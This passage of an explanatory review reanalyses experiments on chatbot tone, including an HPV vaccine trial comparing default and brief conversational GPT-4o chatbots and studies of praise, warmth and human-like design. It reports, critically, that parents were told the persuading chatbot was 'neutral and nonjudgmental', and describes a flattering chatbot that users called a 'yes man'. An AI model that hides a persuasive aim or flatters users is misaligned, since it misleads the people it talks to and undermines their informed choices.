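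Robin's advantage also seemed to fade. On the first task, people trusted it more than the automated agent (5.73 against 5.24). By the third, the difference had shrunk to about 0.2 and was no longer detectable, even though the chatbot was working again. Law and colleagues suspect that people become less sensitive to a chatbot's look and tone after a couple of exchanges. The effect would have to wear off very fast, since the whole session lasted 5.8 minutes on average. The evidence for fading is weaker than it looks, because a detectable difference on one task and an undetectable one on another may differ only by chance. Among the 77 people whose chatbot never failed, Robin's lead was 0.74, then 0.87, then 0.38, so it did not shrink steadily.

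Most of the other experiments almost entirely excluded failed conversations. Araujo gave people an easy task. Van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht dropped participants who completed fewer than three of the four conversations, and note that their results may not hold when a conversation goes wrong. Law and colleagues cite case reports in which live customer-service chatbots gave no help in 16 to 25 per cent of conversations. The effect of "woohoo" on those customers is largely unknown, but probably negative.

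### The 2026 near-replication and rising expectations

All of these researchers collected their data before language-model chatbots became common, so their participants had a different idea of what a chatbot was. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication of the Booky experiment. The conversational human voice again raised social presence and, through it, improved attitudes to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The voice had no detectable total effect on warmth or competence, and brand familiarity again made no difference. The lack of a total effect on warmth does not strictly contradict the original experiment, which reported the gain in warmth as an indirect effect through social presence.

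One explanation is that people now expect more of chatbots. In 2019 a chatbot that said "woohoo" was a novelty. Rohden and Espartel (2026) note that older chatbots followed rules and gave standard replies, which left little room for emotional expression, whereas language models can adapt to a user's tone. Tsai and Chuan similarly say that people now require replies that respond to what they have just written. Someone who talks to a fluent language model every day may not notice that a travel chatbot uses contractions.

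The problem with this explanation is that rising expectations could just as easily widen the gap. If people expect easy conversation, an informal chatbot no longer impresses them, but a stiff one now disappoints them. The effect of tone shrinks only if the informal chatbot's scores fall further than the stiff one's. Araujo's experiment gives a small hint that the gap could widen. Telling people that the chatbot used AI presumably raised their expectations, and it lowered social presence for ChatBotX but not for Emma, so the gap grew. A proper test would compare both chatbots' average scores in 2019 and 2026 to see whether the informal one's had fallen further.

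Repeat studies may find smaller effects for purely statistical reasons. With 125 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.35 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.25, every study of that size that reports a significant result has overestimated it. Journals prefer significant results, so the first published study of an effect tends to overestimate it, and a repeat will usually find a smaller effect even if people's expectations haven't changed.

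There is also some evidence against a general decline. In three experiments with a total of 643 people, Rohden and Espartel still found that empathic wording made a chatbot seem warmer and more competent. Empathic wording is closer to van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht's friendly remarks than to their informal grammar, and sympathy may have kept an effect that slang has lost, though this is a guess. Exaggerated early estimates seem the safer explanation for most of the shrinkage, because they would produce it whether or not users had changed.

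People may also now expect different things from chatbots. Derner and colleagues cite research suggesting that how human a chatbot seems depends less on warmth than on clarity, consistency and precise language. If that is right, a designer who wants a chatbot to seem human in 2026 should focus less on emoticons and more on whether its answers make sense.

### Whether social presence explains the benefits

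A rise in social presence is not enough to justify informal chatbots, since companies presumably want social presence as a means to something else. The approximate values of Cohen's d below are the published differences divided by each sample's standard deviation. For the two travel experiments, the total effect on brand attitude is the sum of the published direct and indirect effects.

| Experiment | People | Effect on social presence | Total effect on the outcome |
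|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo, flower shop | 175 | 0.15 | attitude to company 0.13, satisfaction 0.22 |
| Liebrecht and colleagues, furniture shop | 122 | 0.60 | brand attitude 0.15, interaction quality −0.20 |
| van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht, informal grammar and emoticons | 98 | 0.82 (TUI), 1.25 (unknown brand) | brand attitude 0.85 (TUI), 1.17 (unknown brand) |
| van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht, friendly remarks | 101 | 1.50 (TUI), 0.64 (unknown brand) | brand attitude 0.88 (TUI), 0.13 (unknown brand) |
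| Law and colleagues, bank | 251 | 0.31 | general trust 0.23 |

The travel chatbots stand out. Their effects are uncertain by half a standard deviation or more in either direction, but most of the gains in brand attitude are too large to dismiss. Participants were randomly assigned, so the change of wording caused these gains. The gains are harder to interpret because the brand attitude questions resembled the social presence questions. Participants rated whether the brand was "communicative", "empathetic" and "friendly", among other things, and whether the chat felt social, personal and warm. People will say a brand is friendlier if its chatbot is friendlier, but that doesn't show they would book another flight.

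The overlap matters even more for the claim that social presence explains the gains. The researchers randomised tone but not social presence, so a good mood, or a habit of ticking high numbers, can inflate the estimated link between social presence and the outcome:

estimated indirect effect = effect of tone on social presence × (true effect of social presence + effect of shared influences)

The total effect does not change, so the direct effect falls by as much as the indirect effect rises. In the furniture-shop experiment, informal tone raised social presence by 0.83 points, and each extra point of social presence went with 0.27 more points of interaction quality. Suppose that mood and similar influences produced all of that 0.27, and that social presence has no effect on quality. Informal tone would then have lowered quality by 0.26 points, none of it through social presence. The analysis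 would still report the figures that Liebrecht and colleagues published, an indirect effect of 0.22 (0.83 × 0.27) and a direct effect of −0.48 (−0.26 − 0.22).

Social presence may still have had a real effect, since that would produce the same figures. But a correlation of only about 0.28 between the two ratings, among people who used the same style of chatbot, would be enough to produce the result even if social presence had no effect. Correlations can be much higher than that. In Tsai and Chuan's experiment, how entertaining people found the chatbot correlated at 0.90 with their willingness to recommend the website, which is close to what asking the same question twice would give.

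Liebrecht and colleagues nevertheless treat the indirect effect as support for their hypothesis and advise companies to add informal cues, arguing that these raise social presence, which can improve the interaction. A furniture shop that followed this advice would have seen the quality of its interactions stay the same or fall slightly.

This problem is worse in surveys with no experiment. The literature review mentioned earlier summarises a survey by Jiang and colleagues, in which customers who found a chatbot responsive and conversational in tone were also more satisfied and more willing to buy. The survey did not randomise even the chatbot's tone, so satisfied customers may have remembered it as more conversational than it was.

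A better test would change social presence without changing the tone, then measure whether the outcome also changed. Araujo came close. The AI introduction lowered ChatBotX's social presence by 0.95 points without changing its wording. If social presence drives people's attitude to a company, those participants should have viewed the flower shop somewhat less favourably, but the article does not report whether they did. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because an announcement about AI may directly change people's opinion of a company. A human name and face could also raise social presence without changing the wording, though the experience of Red Bull's Xiao-Luo suggests checking first that they do.

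## The HPV vaccine trial that compared a conversational and a default chatbot

The HPV vaccine trial used a language model, GPT-4o, and asked parents about a decision for their own child, whereas in the customer-service experiments a designer wrote every reply and participants mostly rated a brand they had little stake in. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* that talking to the chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate, but that three minutes with a government text raised it at least as much. They mainly wanted to know whether chatbots beat existing material, so their main comparisons are with no message and with the government text. The difference between the two chatbot styles was a side question, and readers have to work it out from the figures.

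The published paper covers 1,297 randomised parents. The researchers' 2025 preprint covers the 930 left after they excluded people who failed attention checks, seemed to be bots or gave a different initial for their child in the second survey. Almost all the detail about the conversations comes from the preprint. The two chatbots' effects are slightly larger in the published paper, but the default chatbot has the larger effect in both versions.

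### How the trial worked

Sehgal and colleagues recruited parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two websites that pay people to take part in research. Parents qualified if they had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine (11 to 17, or 12 to 17 in the UK) who had not received it, or if they did not know whether the child had. The average parent was 43, and 72 per cent were women. The sample in the preprint had 600 Americans, 303 Britons and only 27 Canadians.

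The trial did not require parents to oppose the vaccine. Before it began, parents put their chance of vaccinating within twelve months at about 27 out of 100 on average, with a spread of about 35 points, so the sample included both firm refusers and parents who had not got round to it.

Each parent filled in two surveys. The first asked about their intentions and had them score possible reasons for not vaccinating, such as side effects or the child's age. The second, a week later, contained the experiment. The gap was meant to make it harder for parents to guess the hypothesis.

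At the start of the second survey, a computer randomly assigned parents to one of four groups. One group went straight to the questions. Another read a text from their country's health authority (589 to 680 words), which stayed on screen for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot, which used the default style with one group and the conversational style with the other. The chatbot received each parent's highest-scored reason for hesitating so it could begin with that worry.

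Parents knew they were talking to an AI. The screen before the chat called it "neutral and nonjudgmental", although it had been instructed to persuade them. Both chatbot groups saw the same screen, so it can't explain a difference between them. But it may have made parents trust both chatbots more than they would trust one that a health service openly uses to promote vaccination.

### What one sentence did to the chatbot

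Both system prompts instructed GPT-4o to persuade parents "very effectively", acknowledge their concerns, correct mistaken beliefs, keep the conversation going over several turns and use simple language. The conversational version had an extra sentence with instructions to keep replies short and conversational, at most three sentences long.

In effect, the trial compared two friendly chatbots, a long-winded default one and a brief conversational one. In the preprint's sample conversation, the default chatbot says hello, praises a parent's question and offers to make everything as easy as possible. It also mentions "many parents I've spoken with", a more human claim than any in the conversational sample. The conversational chatbot says "Hi there!" and uses contractions, but no slang, emoticons or jokes. It is more restrained than Booky, the travel chatbot that wrote "woohoo".

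In the sample conversations, the conversational chatbot's brevity also affected what it told parents about side effects. When asked about them, the default chatbot listed five kinds, explained that teenagers sometimes faint and should sit or lie down after the injection, and cited the CDC and the World Health Organization. The conversational chatbot named three and added that they were much less worrying than cancer. Both answers are friendly, but the default chatbot's answer gives more information to a parent who fears side effects.

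In the trial's registration, copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Conversations With AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, the researchers describe the default replies as longer and structured and the conversational replies as short. The default chatbot wrote an average of 821 words per conversation and the conversational one 373, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a news summary of the published paper. The preprint gives similar averages of 873 and 377. Parents who used the conversational chatbot therefore read less, on average, than parents given the government text.

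### The published result

Immediately after the intervention, all three treatments had raised parents' stated chance of vaccinating compared with no message:

| Group | Cohen's d against no message | 95% interval | Approximate gain in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 13.5 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 12 |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 | 8.4 |

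The gain for the government text is the published figure. The conversational chatbot's gain is that figure minus 5.05 points, the difference ReachMD reports. The default chatbot's gain is its published effect size (d) multiplied by a standard deviation of about 25 points, which the other figures imply.

The conversational chatbot was clearly worse than the government text, but the default chatbot was not clearly different from it. This doesn't show that the conversational chatbot was clearly worse than the default one. If the default chatbot falls between the other two, it can be too close to each of them for the trial to detect a difference.

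The two chatbots differ by 0.15 standard deviations in the table. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.09 for this difference, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval of −0.03 to 0.33. The default chatbot was probably more persuasive, but the data are compatible with no difference.

### The two chatbots compared directly

The preprint reports more outcomes. It gives each chatbot's ratings relative to the government text, so subtracting one from the other gives the gap between the chatbots. For empathy, rated on a five-point scale, the default chatbot scored 0.24 points above the government text and the conversational one 0.07 points below it, so the default chatbot scored 0.31 points higher than the conversational one.

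The uncertainty of the gap depends on how much parents' ratings vary and on how many parents were in each group. The residual standard deviation, meaning the spread left over once the analysis has taken account of the groups, was 1.14 for empathy. There were 223 parents in the default group and 226 in the conversational one, so:

standard error = 1.14 × √(1/223 + 1/226) = 1.14 × 0.094 ≈ 0.11

The gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The same calculation works for the other outcomes, including intention, where the default chatbot led by about 3.2 points.

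| Outcome in the preprint | Default chatbot's lead | Standard error | 95% interval | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (five-point scale) | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Usefulness (five-point scale) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.19 |
| How relatable it was (five-point scale) | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Perceived effectiveness of the message | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.18 to 1.18 | 0.14 |
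| Intention to vaccinate (out of 100) | 3.2 | 2.2 | −1.1 to 7.5 | 0.14 |

The default chatbot did better on all five outcomes, but only its lead in empathy is well supported. That lead would still be significant after a strict correction for testing five outcomes, but its lead in usefulness would not. The evidence that parents found the conversational chatbot less empathetic is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it persuaded them less.

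The trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of 0.14 standard deviations in intention. It would have needed more than 800 parents in each chatbot group for an 80 per cent chance of finding a gap that size, and the preprint had fewer than 230. A difference that small could still matter to a health service that reaches a million parents, so the lack of a significant result is a poor reason to treat the two styles as equal.

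The two groups also differed slightly by chance before the trial started. In the preprint, 26.5 per cent of parents in the default group had a child with at least one COVID-19 vaccination, against 17.7 per cent in the conversational group. Parents who had already accepted one contested vaccine might be easier to persuade about another. But among parents whose child had no COVID-19 vaccination (or who were unsure), the default chatbot still led by 3.2 points, so the imbalance doesn't seem to explain its lead.

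The researchers tested whether each chatbot's effect varied with parents' characteristics. The default chatbot seemed to work better on moderately or very religious parents, and the conversational one seemed to work worse on parents of daughters. Neither pattern deserves much weight. The preprint's table of these tests covers 54 combinations of a parent characteristic and a treatment, and three are significant at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three.

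### Whether parents took part more

In the preprint, parents sent the conversational chatbot more messages than the default one but spent less time with it. Their messages to it were shorter, averaging 10.7 words compared with 14.0 for the default chatbot, but they typed slightly more words to it in total. The difference in total words was statistically significant on a test that compares parents' ranks, which limits the influence of a few very talkative people.

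The preprint's sample conversation shows how short replies lead to more turns. The conversational chatbot ended nearly every reply by asking whether the parent wanted to know anything else, and its answers were so short that the parent usually did. The parent asked in turn about side effects, why other parents worry, safety concerns, and myths of long-term harm, which are nearly the same question. A designer who counts turns would record this parent as engaged, but the parent may just have been trying to get a full answer.

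The time difference is also less informative than it looks. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a review of 190 studies, estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, the default chatbot's extra 496 words would take about two minutes to read, but parents stayed less than one minute longer.

Reading everything the default chatbot wrote would take about 220 of the average parent's 307 seconds, leaving 87 for typing and waiting for replies. Reading everything the conversational chatbot wrote would take about 95 of 251 seconds, leaving 156. Parents typed a similar number of words to both chatbots. The conversational group had more replies to wait for, and the instructions warned that a reply could take up to 30 seconds, but parents in the default group probably still skimmed some of what they received. They may not have absorbed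 as much as they would have by reading all 873 words. "Time spent" also combines reading, typing and waiting.

*Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Penn Engineering's account of the trial, states that parents spent more time with the chatbots than with the written material. This is true of the default chatbot, which parents used for 70 seconds longer. They spent only 14 seconds longer with the conversational chatbot, and that difference had a standard error of about 10 seconds, so they may have spent no more time with it than with the written material.

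More time would not necessarily have helped. In a later trial, largely the same team compared a GPT-4.1 chatbot with a single message from the same model (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*). The 915 participants were Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had bowel cancer screening. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot, which wrote an average of 1,226 words to them. Both formats raised their intention to take a stool test by 13 to 14 points, compared with 7.5 points for material written by experts.

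The trial did not establish that the two AI formats were equivalent. For the stool test, the 90 per cent interval for the difference ran from 3 points in favour of the single message to almost 5 in favour of the chatbot. But any benefit from the back-and-forth wasn't large. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot convincing, people most often mentioned its human-like interaction (26 people). The single message did about as well without any interaction, so people may be wrong about what persuaded them.

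### Why the brief version may have done worse

The researchers asked GPT-4o which strategies it would use on a hesitant parent, and narrowed its suggestions to 23. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, rate every sentence from the chatbots and the government texts for each strategy, from 0 (not used) to 3 (used extensively). They averaged the ratings over each conversation. They did not systematically check GPT-4o-mini's ratings against human judgement.

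| | Government text | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words received | 589 to 680 | 873 | 377 |
| Evidence-based information per sentence | 2.07 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Words × evidence score | about 1,310 | about 990 | about 410 |
| Empathy and understanding per sentence | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Parents' own rating of empathy | 2.74 | 2.98 | 2.67 |

The two chatbots' messages were about equally dense in evidence, but the default chatbot wrote more, so it delivered more than twice as much evidence. The government text was nearly twice as dense as either. Multiplying word count by evidence score gives a crude measure of how much evidence each group received, and this measure ranks the three treatments in the same order as their effects on intention.

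This agrees with the view that language models persuade mainly by supplying information, though three treatments would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Within the chatbot conversations, heavier use of evidence was associated with lower intention to vaccinate. That could count against the information explanation, or it could mean that parents who are already sceptical ask for more evidence.

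GPT-4o-mini classified almost no sentences in the government text as empathetic and many in the conversational chatbot's replies, but parents rated the two about equally empathetic, so they weren't judging empathy only by sympathetic wording. Perhaps they found it considerate when a text answered the questions a worried parent has, and a bit brisk when a chatbot said it understood and then offered two sentences. The trial can't confirm this, but it would explain why parents rated the conversational chatbot less empathetic than the default one.

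Another explanation is counselling technique. GPT-4o-mini also rated each conversation for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor helps people to state their own reasons for changing. The conversational chatbot scored lower than the default chatbot on every technique. It asked fewer open-ended questions, summarised less, and above all gave less affirmation, which means recognising a person's efforts and good intentions (1.48 against 1.99). Its three-sentence replies left little room to tell parents that they were right to think carefully.

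These scores can account for the whole gap in intention, at least statistically. In the researchers' regression, each extra point of affirmation went with 10.2 more points of intention, and each extra point of sharing knowledge with 7.8 more. The default chatbot's lead then breaks down as follows:

- affirmation: 0.51 × 10.2 = 5.2 points
- sharing knowledge: 0.23 × 7.8 = 1.8 points
- the other techniques together: −1.7 points
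- everything else about the default chatbot: −2.1 points

These add up to 3.2. The last figure means that the conversational chatbot did about 2 points better than the default one in conversations with equal scores on technique, with a standard error of 2.7. So brevity and informality may do no harm as long as the chatbot affirms and informs as much as the default one does, which is difficult in three sentences.

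This analysis is weak because the researchers randomised the prompt and not the affirmation. A parent who tells a chatbot that they are thinking of booking an appointment will get warm encouragement, but that parent was going to report a high intention anyway. The strategy analysis shows the same problem clearly. In one of the researchers' models, each extra point on the scale of empathy the chatbot expressed was associated with an intention more than 23 points lower afterwards. It is much more plausible that frightened parents attract sympathy than that sympathy puts them off vaccines.

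Another regression adjusted for the mix of persuasion strategies instead of counselling technique, and the conversational chatbot's deficit stayed at 3.19 points, with a standard error of 2.31. The mix of strategies therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. But the strategy scores are averages per sentence, so this analysis could not capture the most obvious difference between the chatbots, that one wrote far more sentences.

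The researchers also asked parents again how important 13 concerns about the vaccine were to them. The government text and the default chatbot lowered the average importance. The conversational chatbot did not, though it made two concerns less important to parents, that nobody had recommended the vaccine and that it wasn't necessary. A chatbot that gives short answers may address only the worry a parent raises.

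### Fifteen and forty-five days later

The ranking of the two chatbots is less stable over time. In the published paper, according to ReachMD, the government text and the conversational chatbot still had an effect after 15 days (d = 0.18 and 0.11, respectively), but the default chatbot did not. After 45 days, only the government text still had an effect (d = 0.17, or 5.9 points).

In the preprint, the two chatbots performed nearly equally after 15 days. Parents in the default group were 2.8 points above the no-message group and parents in the conversational group were 2.4 points above it, each with a standard error of more than 2. A small change in who was included in the analysis could make either difference statistically significant, so the 15-day result is not good evidence that the conversational style had become more effective than the default. After 45 days, the default group was 3.9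 points above the no-message group and the conversational group 1.8 points above it, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The values of d also exaggerate how quickly the effects faded, because the paper seems to use different standard deviations for its immediate and later figures. The government text's effect was 13.5 points (d = 0.53) after the intervention and 5.9 points (d = 0.17) at 45 days, which implies standard deviations of about 25 and 35. The later effect was about 44 per cent of the first when measured in points, but appears to be only 32 per cent when measured in d.

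None of the treatments detectably increased the share of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. In the preprint, the share was 1 to 3 percentage points higher in the three treatment groups than in the no-message group after 15 days, with a standard error of about 2, so the trial could have missed an increase of several points. Alison Buttenheim, one of the researchers, told Penn Engineering that vaccination "is more than a communication problem", since parents also need time, money and a doctor.

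A longer intervention in China did change behaviour. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports that 7.1 per cent of parents who had two weeks' access to a chatbot vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, against 1.8 per cent of parents who received usual care. Of the 92 chatbot users counted, 75 had made a booking. The trial had no group that received good written material for the same two weeks, so we don't know whether the chatbot would have worked better than a leaflet.

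### What the design leaves open

The chatbots differed in length, layout and content as well as tone, so the informal tone may have helped a little while the missing information hurt more, or tone may have had no effect.

The conversational style may have an advantage that this trial could not measure, because parents were paid and had to stay for at least three minutes. Short, chatty replies might keep people from closing the window in the first thirty seconds, while a page-long answer might drive them away. The trial therefore can't show which chatbot parents would have chosen to keep talking to. Neil Sehgal, the first author, made a similar point to Penn Engineering about the government text, wondering whether all hesitant parents would really spend three minutes on a CDC web page.

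Fewer parents finished the survey in the chatbot groups than in the others. If the chatbot annoyed the parents who dropped out, the results from those who remained overstate how well the chatbots worked. In the colorectal trial, 5.6 per cent of the chatbot group dropped out after the first questions, against 2.0 per cent of those who received no message. Sehgal and colleagues repeated that trial's analysis assuming that people who left had not changed their minds, and the results barely changed. Dropout of that size would not reverse the vaccine result either, but it could shift a 3-point gap between two chatbots if more people dropped out with one style than the other.

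In the preprint, the researchers suggest that small conversational changes may not be enough to raise social presence or persuasion. That is a reasonable reading of their data on persuasion, but it is a guess about social presence, because they never asked parents whether the chatbot felt like a person. The closest thing they measured was empathy, which is a poor substitute. Araujo's Emma and the informal furniture-shop chatbot, which the researchers had in mind, might have seemed more present without seeming more understanding.

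Calling the tweak "small" is also questionable. It was a small change to the prompt, but it cut the text parents received by more than half. The researchers argue elsewhere in the preprint that prompt wording matters less with newer models, and cite a study of conspiracy beliefs in which most variations in the instructions made no significant difference. Their own empathy result is some evidence against this argument.

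A fairer test of tone would compare four chatbots instead of two, with short and long versions of both a neutral and an informal chatbot. If the informal versions did better at both lengths, tone would have an effect of its own. Requiring every chatbot to mention the same facts would also help, since short replies otherwise leave some out. A model newer than GPT-4o might fit more into three sentences, which would reduce the disadvantage of short replies found in this trial.

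## Experiments on how language-model chatbots are perceived

The vaccine trial changed one sentence of a system prompt and produced two chatbots whose replies differed mainly in length. Most researchers who study how people perceive language-model chatbots write longer instructions, because they want participants to notice the difference. They typically instruct one chatbot to be warm and encouraging and the other to be neutral, professional and concise. Participants do notice, but these instructions change several things at once, so those for the colder chatbot matter as much as those for the warmer one.

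### Praise and politeness

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and either took the user's side or kept presenting both sides, which made four groups. People who talked to the complimentary chatbot rated its social presence at 4.10 out of 7, against 3.56 for the neutral one, on questions much like those of Gnewuch and colleagues. The partial eta squared was .03, so the chatbot's manner accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis did not explain. The gain was about 0.3 standard deviations, half the gain from the informal style in the scripted furniture shop.

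Sun and Wang prompted the complimentary chatbot to use a warm tone, praise and clear conversational language. They prompted the neutral chatbot to use concise, structured, professional language without praise or emotion. In the sample conversations, the complimentary chatbot writes "Oh, I totally get why you feel that way!" and ends its replies by asking for the user's thoughts. The neutral one writes sentences such as "Machine response times exceed human capability." Sun and Wang acknowledge that the neutral chatbot is also more formal, so their result could reflect a positive effect of praise, a positive effect of informality or a negative effect of sounding like a technical report.

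It is also unclear how much more complimentary the first chatbot seemed. Participants rated how encouraging, warm, friendly and polite each chatbot was, and the first averaged 4.97 and the other 4.81. That gap is about as large as its standard error, yet the paper reports it as significant (p = .012), so one of these figures is probably a misprint. In a pretest with 98 people, the gap was a more convincing 0.70.

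Sun and Wang estimate that the rise in social presence increased trust. The largest estimate, 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, was for affective trust, an emotional bond measured with statements such as "the chatbot would respond caringly to my concerns". The estimate for cognitive trust, the belief that the chatbot is reliable and well informed, was 0.16 points. Both are indirect effects, and Sun and Wang don't report the total effect on trust, so readers can't tell whether people trusted the complimentary chatbot more than the neutral one.

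They also asked whether the chatbot seemed authentic, using statements about whether its messages felt artificial, insincere or designed to please. The answer depended on whether it agreed with the user:

| Manner | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The difference within each row is smaller than two standard errors, but the reversal between the rows is statistically significant (p = .033). Praise from a chatbot that agreed with everything seemed fake. In their comments, 26 of the roughly 56 people in that group voiced suspicion, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Praise from a chatbot that also mentioned the other side seemed more sincere, perhaps because a flatterer would have left out the objections. Averaged over both stances, the complimentary chatbot seemed no more authentic than the neutral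 one (3.79 against 3.90).

*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) is a cleaner test of wording because it kept the facts constant and changed only the style. The 140 American participants, whose average age was 66, followed illustrated stories about Arthur, an older man who lives alone with a voice assistant called Robin. Robin reminds Arthur of a chore or warns him of a danger, then explains why. GPT-5 wrote each explanation in four styles, and 35 people heard each style. The same synthetic voice read every explanation in a neutral tone.

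In the reminder to put out the rubbish, for example, the agreeable Robin adds, "I thought a reminder now might be helpful," while the disagreeable one adds, "Take it out now." The enthusiastic one calls it the "perfect time to get it done!", and the terse one states only the facts.

The agreeable assistant did better than the disagreeable one on six of seven measures. Based on the published effect sizes, a random listener from the agreeable group would rate Robin's empathy higher than a random listener from the disagreeable group about 69 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was also 69 per cent for likeability, 67 per cent for trust, and 53 per cent for perceived intelligence, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

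People gave Robin the maximum score for intelligence in 39 per cent of ratings, which left little room for a difference to appear. But when Mathur and colleagues compared the two effects directly, agreeableness affected ratings of empathy more than ratings of intelligence, by 0.78 standard deviations (interval 0.23 to 1.39). People thought Robin more intelligent, and trusted it more, when it cited live sensor readings than when it cited something Arthur had told it earlier, but they did not find it more empathetic.

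Enthusiasm had no detectable effect on any of the seven ratings. In a separate check, people identified the more enthusiastic of two replies 88 per cent of the time, so the difference in style was easy to notice. But with groups of 35, the study could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it may have missed a modest effect. Sensor readings raised the terse assistant's ratings by 0.31 points out of five for trust and 0.63 out of seven for willingness to adopt it, but barely raised the enthusiastic assistant's. People may find a bare statement more acceptable when it reports something a machine has just measured.

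The agreeableness result has two limits. Participants rated Robin's treatment of Arthur, not a conversation of their own. The disagreeable assistant was also deliberately uncooperative and blunt, and few companies would sell one like it. The study is good evidence that rudeness makes people see an assistant less favorably, but much weaker evidence that extra friendliness improves on ordinary courtesy.

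### Closer but not more trusted

Two German experiments with much larger samples compared human-like and machine-like presentation. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 868 adults used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Half used "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm conversational style. The rest used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and a concise, factual style. Before the chat, everyone read a news article about AI that stressed either its risks or its benefits.

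Kai gave people a stronger sense of social presence than InfoBot did. It also raised parasocial interaction, the one-sided feeling of a relationship that viewers may have with a television presenter, by 0.41 to 0.54 points out of seven, depending on the article, or about half a standard deviation. People trusted Kai 0.15 to 0.19 points less than InfoBot, but this difference could be due to chance. They did not find Kai detectably more credible or useful, and they were not detectably keener to use such a system.

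The analysis nevertheless found that Kai raised trust by 0.26 points through social presence. If the total effect was about −0.17, then everything else about Kai must have lowered trust by about 0.43:

−0.17 − 0.26 = −0.43

Silva Luna and colleagues describe such opposing effects as small and negative, but on these figures the negative part is larger than the gain. A warm manner may reduce trust in some other way. The researchers' questions about the machine's reputation for accuracy showed no effect in the chat, so a loss of that reputation, at least as they measured it, doesn't explain the result.

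Alternatively, the indirect effect of 0.26 may be too high. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block of the questionnaire. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they relaxed it to five or more blocks before analysing the data. Some people who give identical answers within a block mean them, but anyone who ticks the same number throughout inflates the indirect effect. The total effect is the safer result, and it shows no gain in trust.

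The other German experiment seems at first to favour machine-like wording. A different group of 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, described it as precise and objective, or gave neither description. Compared with no description, the precise one raised trust by 0.48 points. The warm one raised it by 0.28 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

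Those gains apply only to readers whose article stressed the risks of AI. Among readers whose article stressed progress, the published coefficients imply that the precise description changed trust by 0.00 (0.48 − 0.48) and the warm one by −0.12 (0.28 − 0.40). The words "precise" and "objective" seem to have reassured only the people who had just read about AI's risks.

Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that people judge an AI by its accuracy when they read about it and by its warmth when they talk to it. The experiments are a weak test of that idea, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the topic and the article changed along with the format. Participants in the article experiment also never talked to the chatbot, so the wording that raised their trust was a journalist's description. That result is some evidence about how to publicise a chatbot but very little about how one should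 talk.

### One design in six countries

The largest experiment, mainly from Google, is reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food, and all of them knew it was an AI.

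The researchers varied two bundles of cues separately, which gave four groups. With the design bundle, the chatbot had a local first name (Alex in English) and a human emoji as its picture, used colloquial language and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. Without it, the chatbot had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral tone. For the sociability bundle, the researchers instructed the model to be warm and empathetic, ask social follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. Without it, the model kept to the facts and the task.

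The design bundle made the chatbot seem more human by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and the sociability bundle did so by 0.18. Together they added 0.39, about the sum of their separate effects. Neither made the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent.

According to the abstract, anthropomorphism rose reliably in all the sampled countries, but the country results are weaker. The full human-like version seemed detectably more human than the plain one in Brazil, Germany and the United States. No difference was detected in Egypt, India or Japan. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.40 standard deviations but not a smaller one. The effect may well exist everywhere and have been too small to detect in some places.

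The pattern isn't a ceiling effect, in which people in the second group of countries already found the chatbot too human-like for the design to add anything. In an earlier study by the same team, with 1,100 people in ten countries, participants in Brazil, Egypt and India rated GPT-4o as more human-like than participants in Germany, Japan and the United States did. But Brazilians still responded to the human-like design, unlike Japanese participants, whose ratings had more room to rise.

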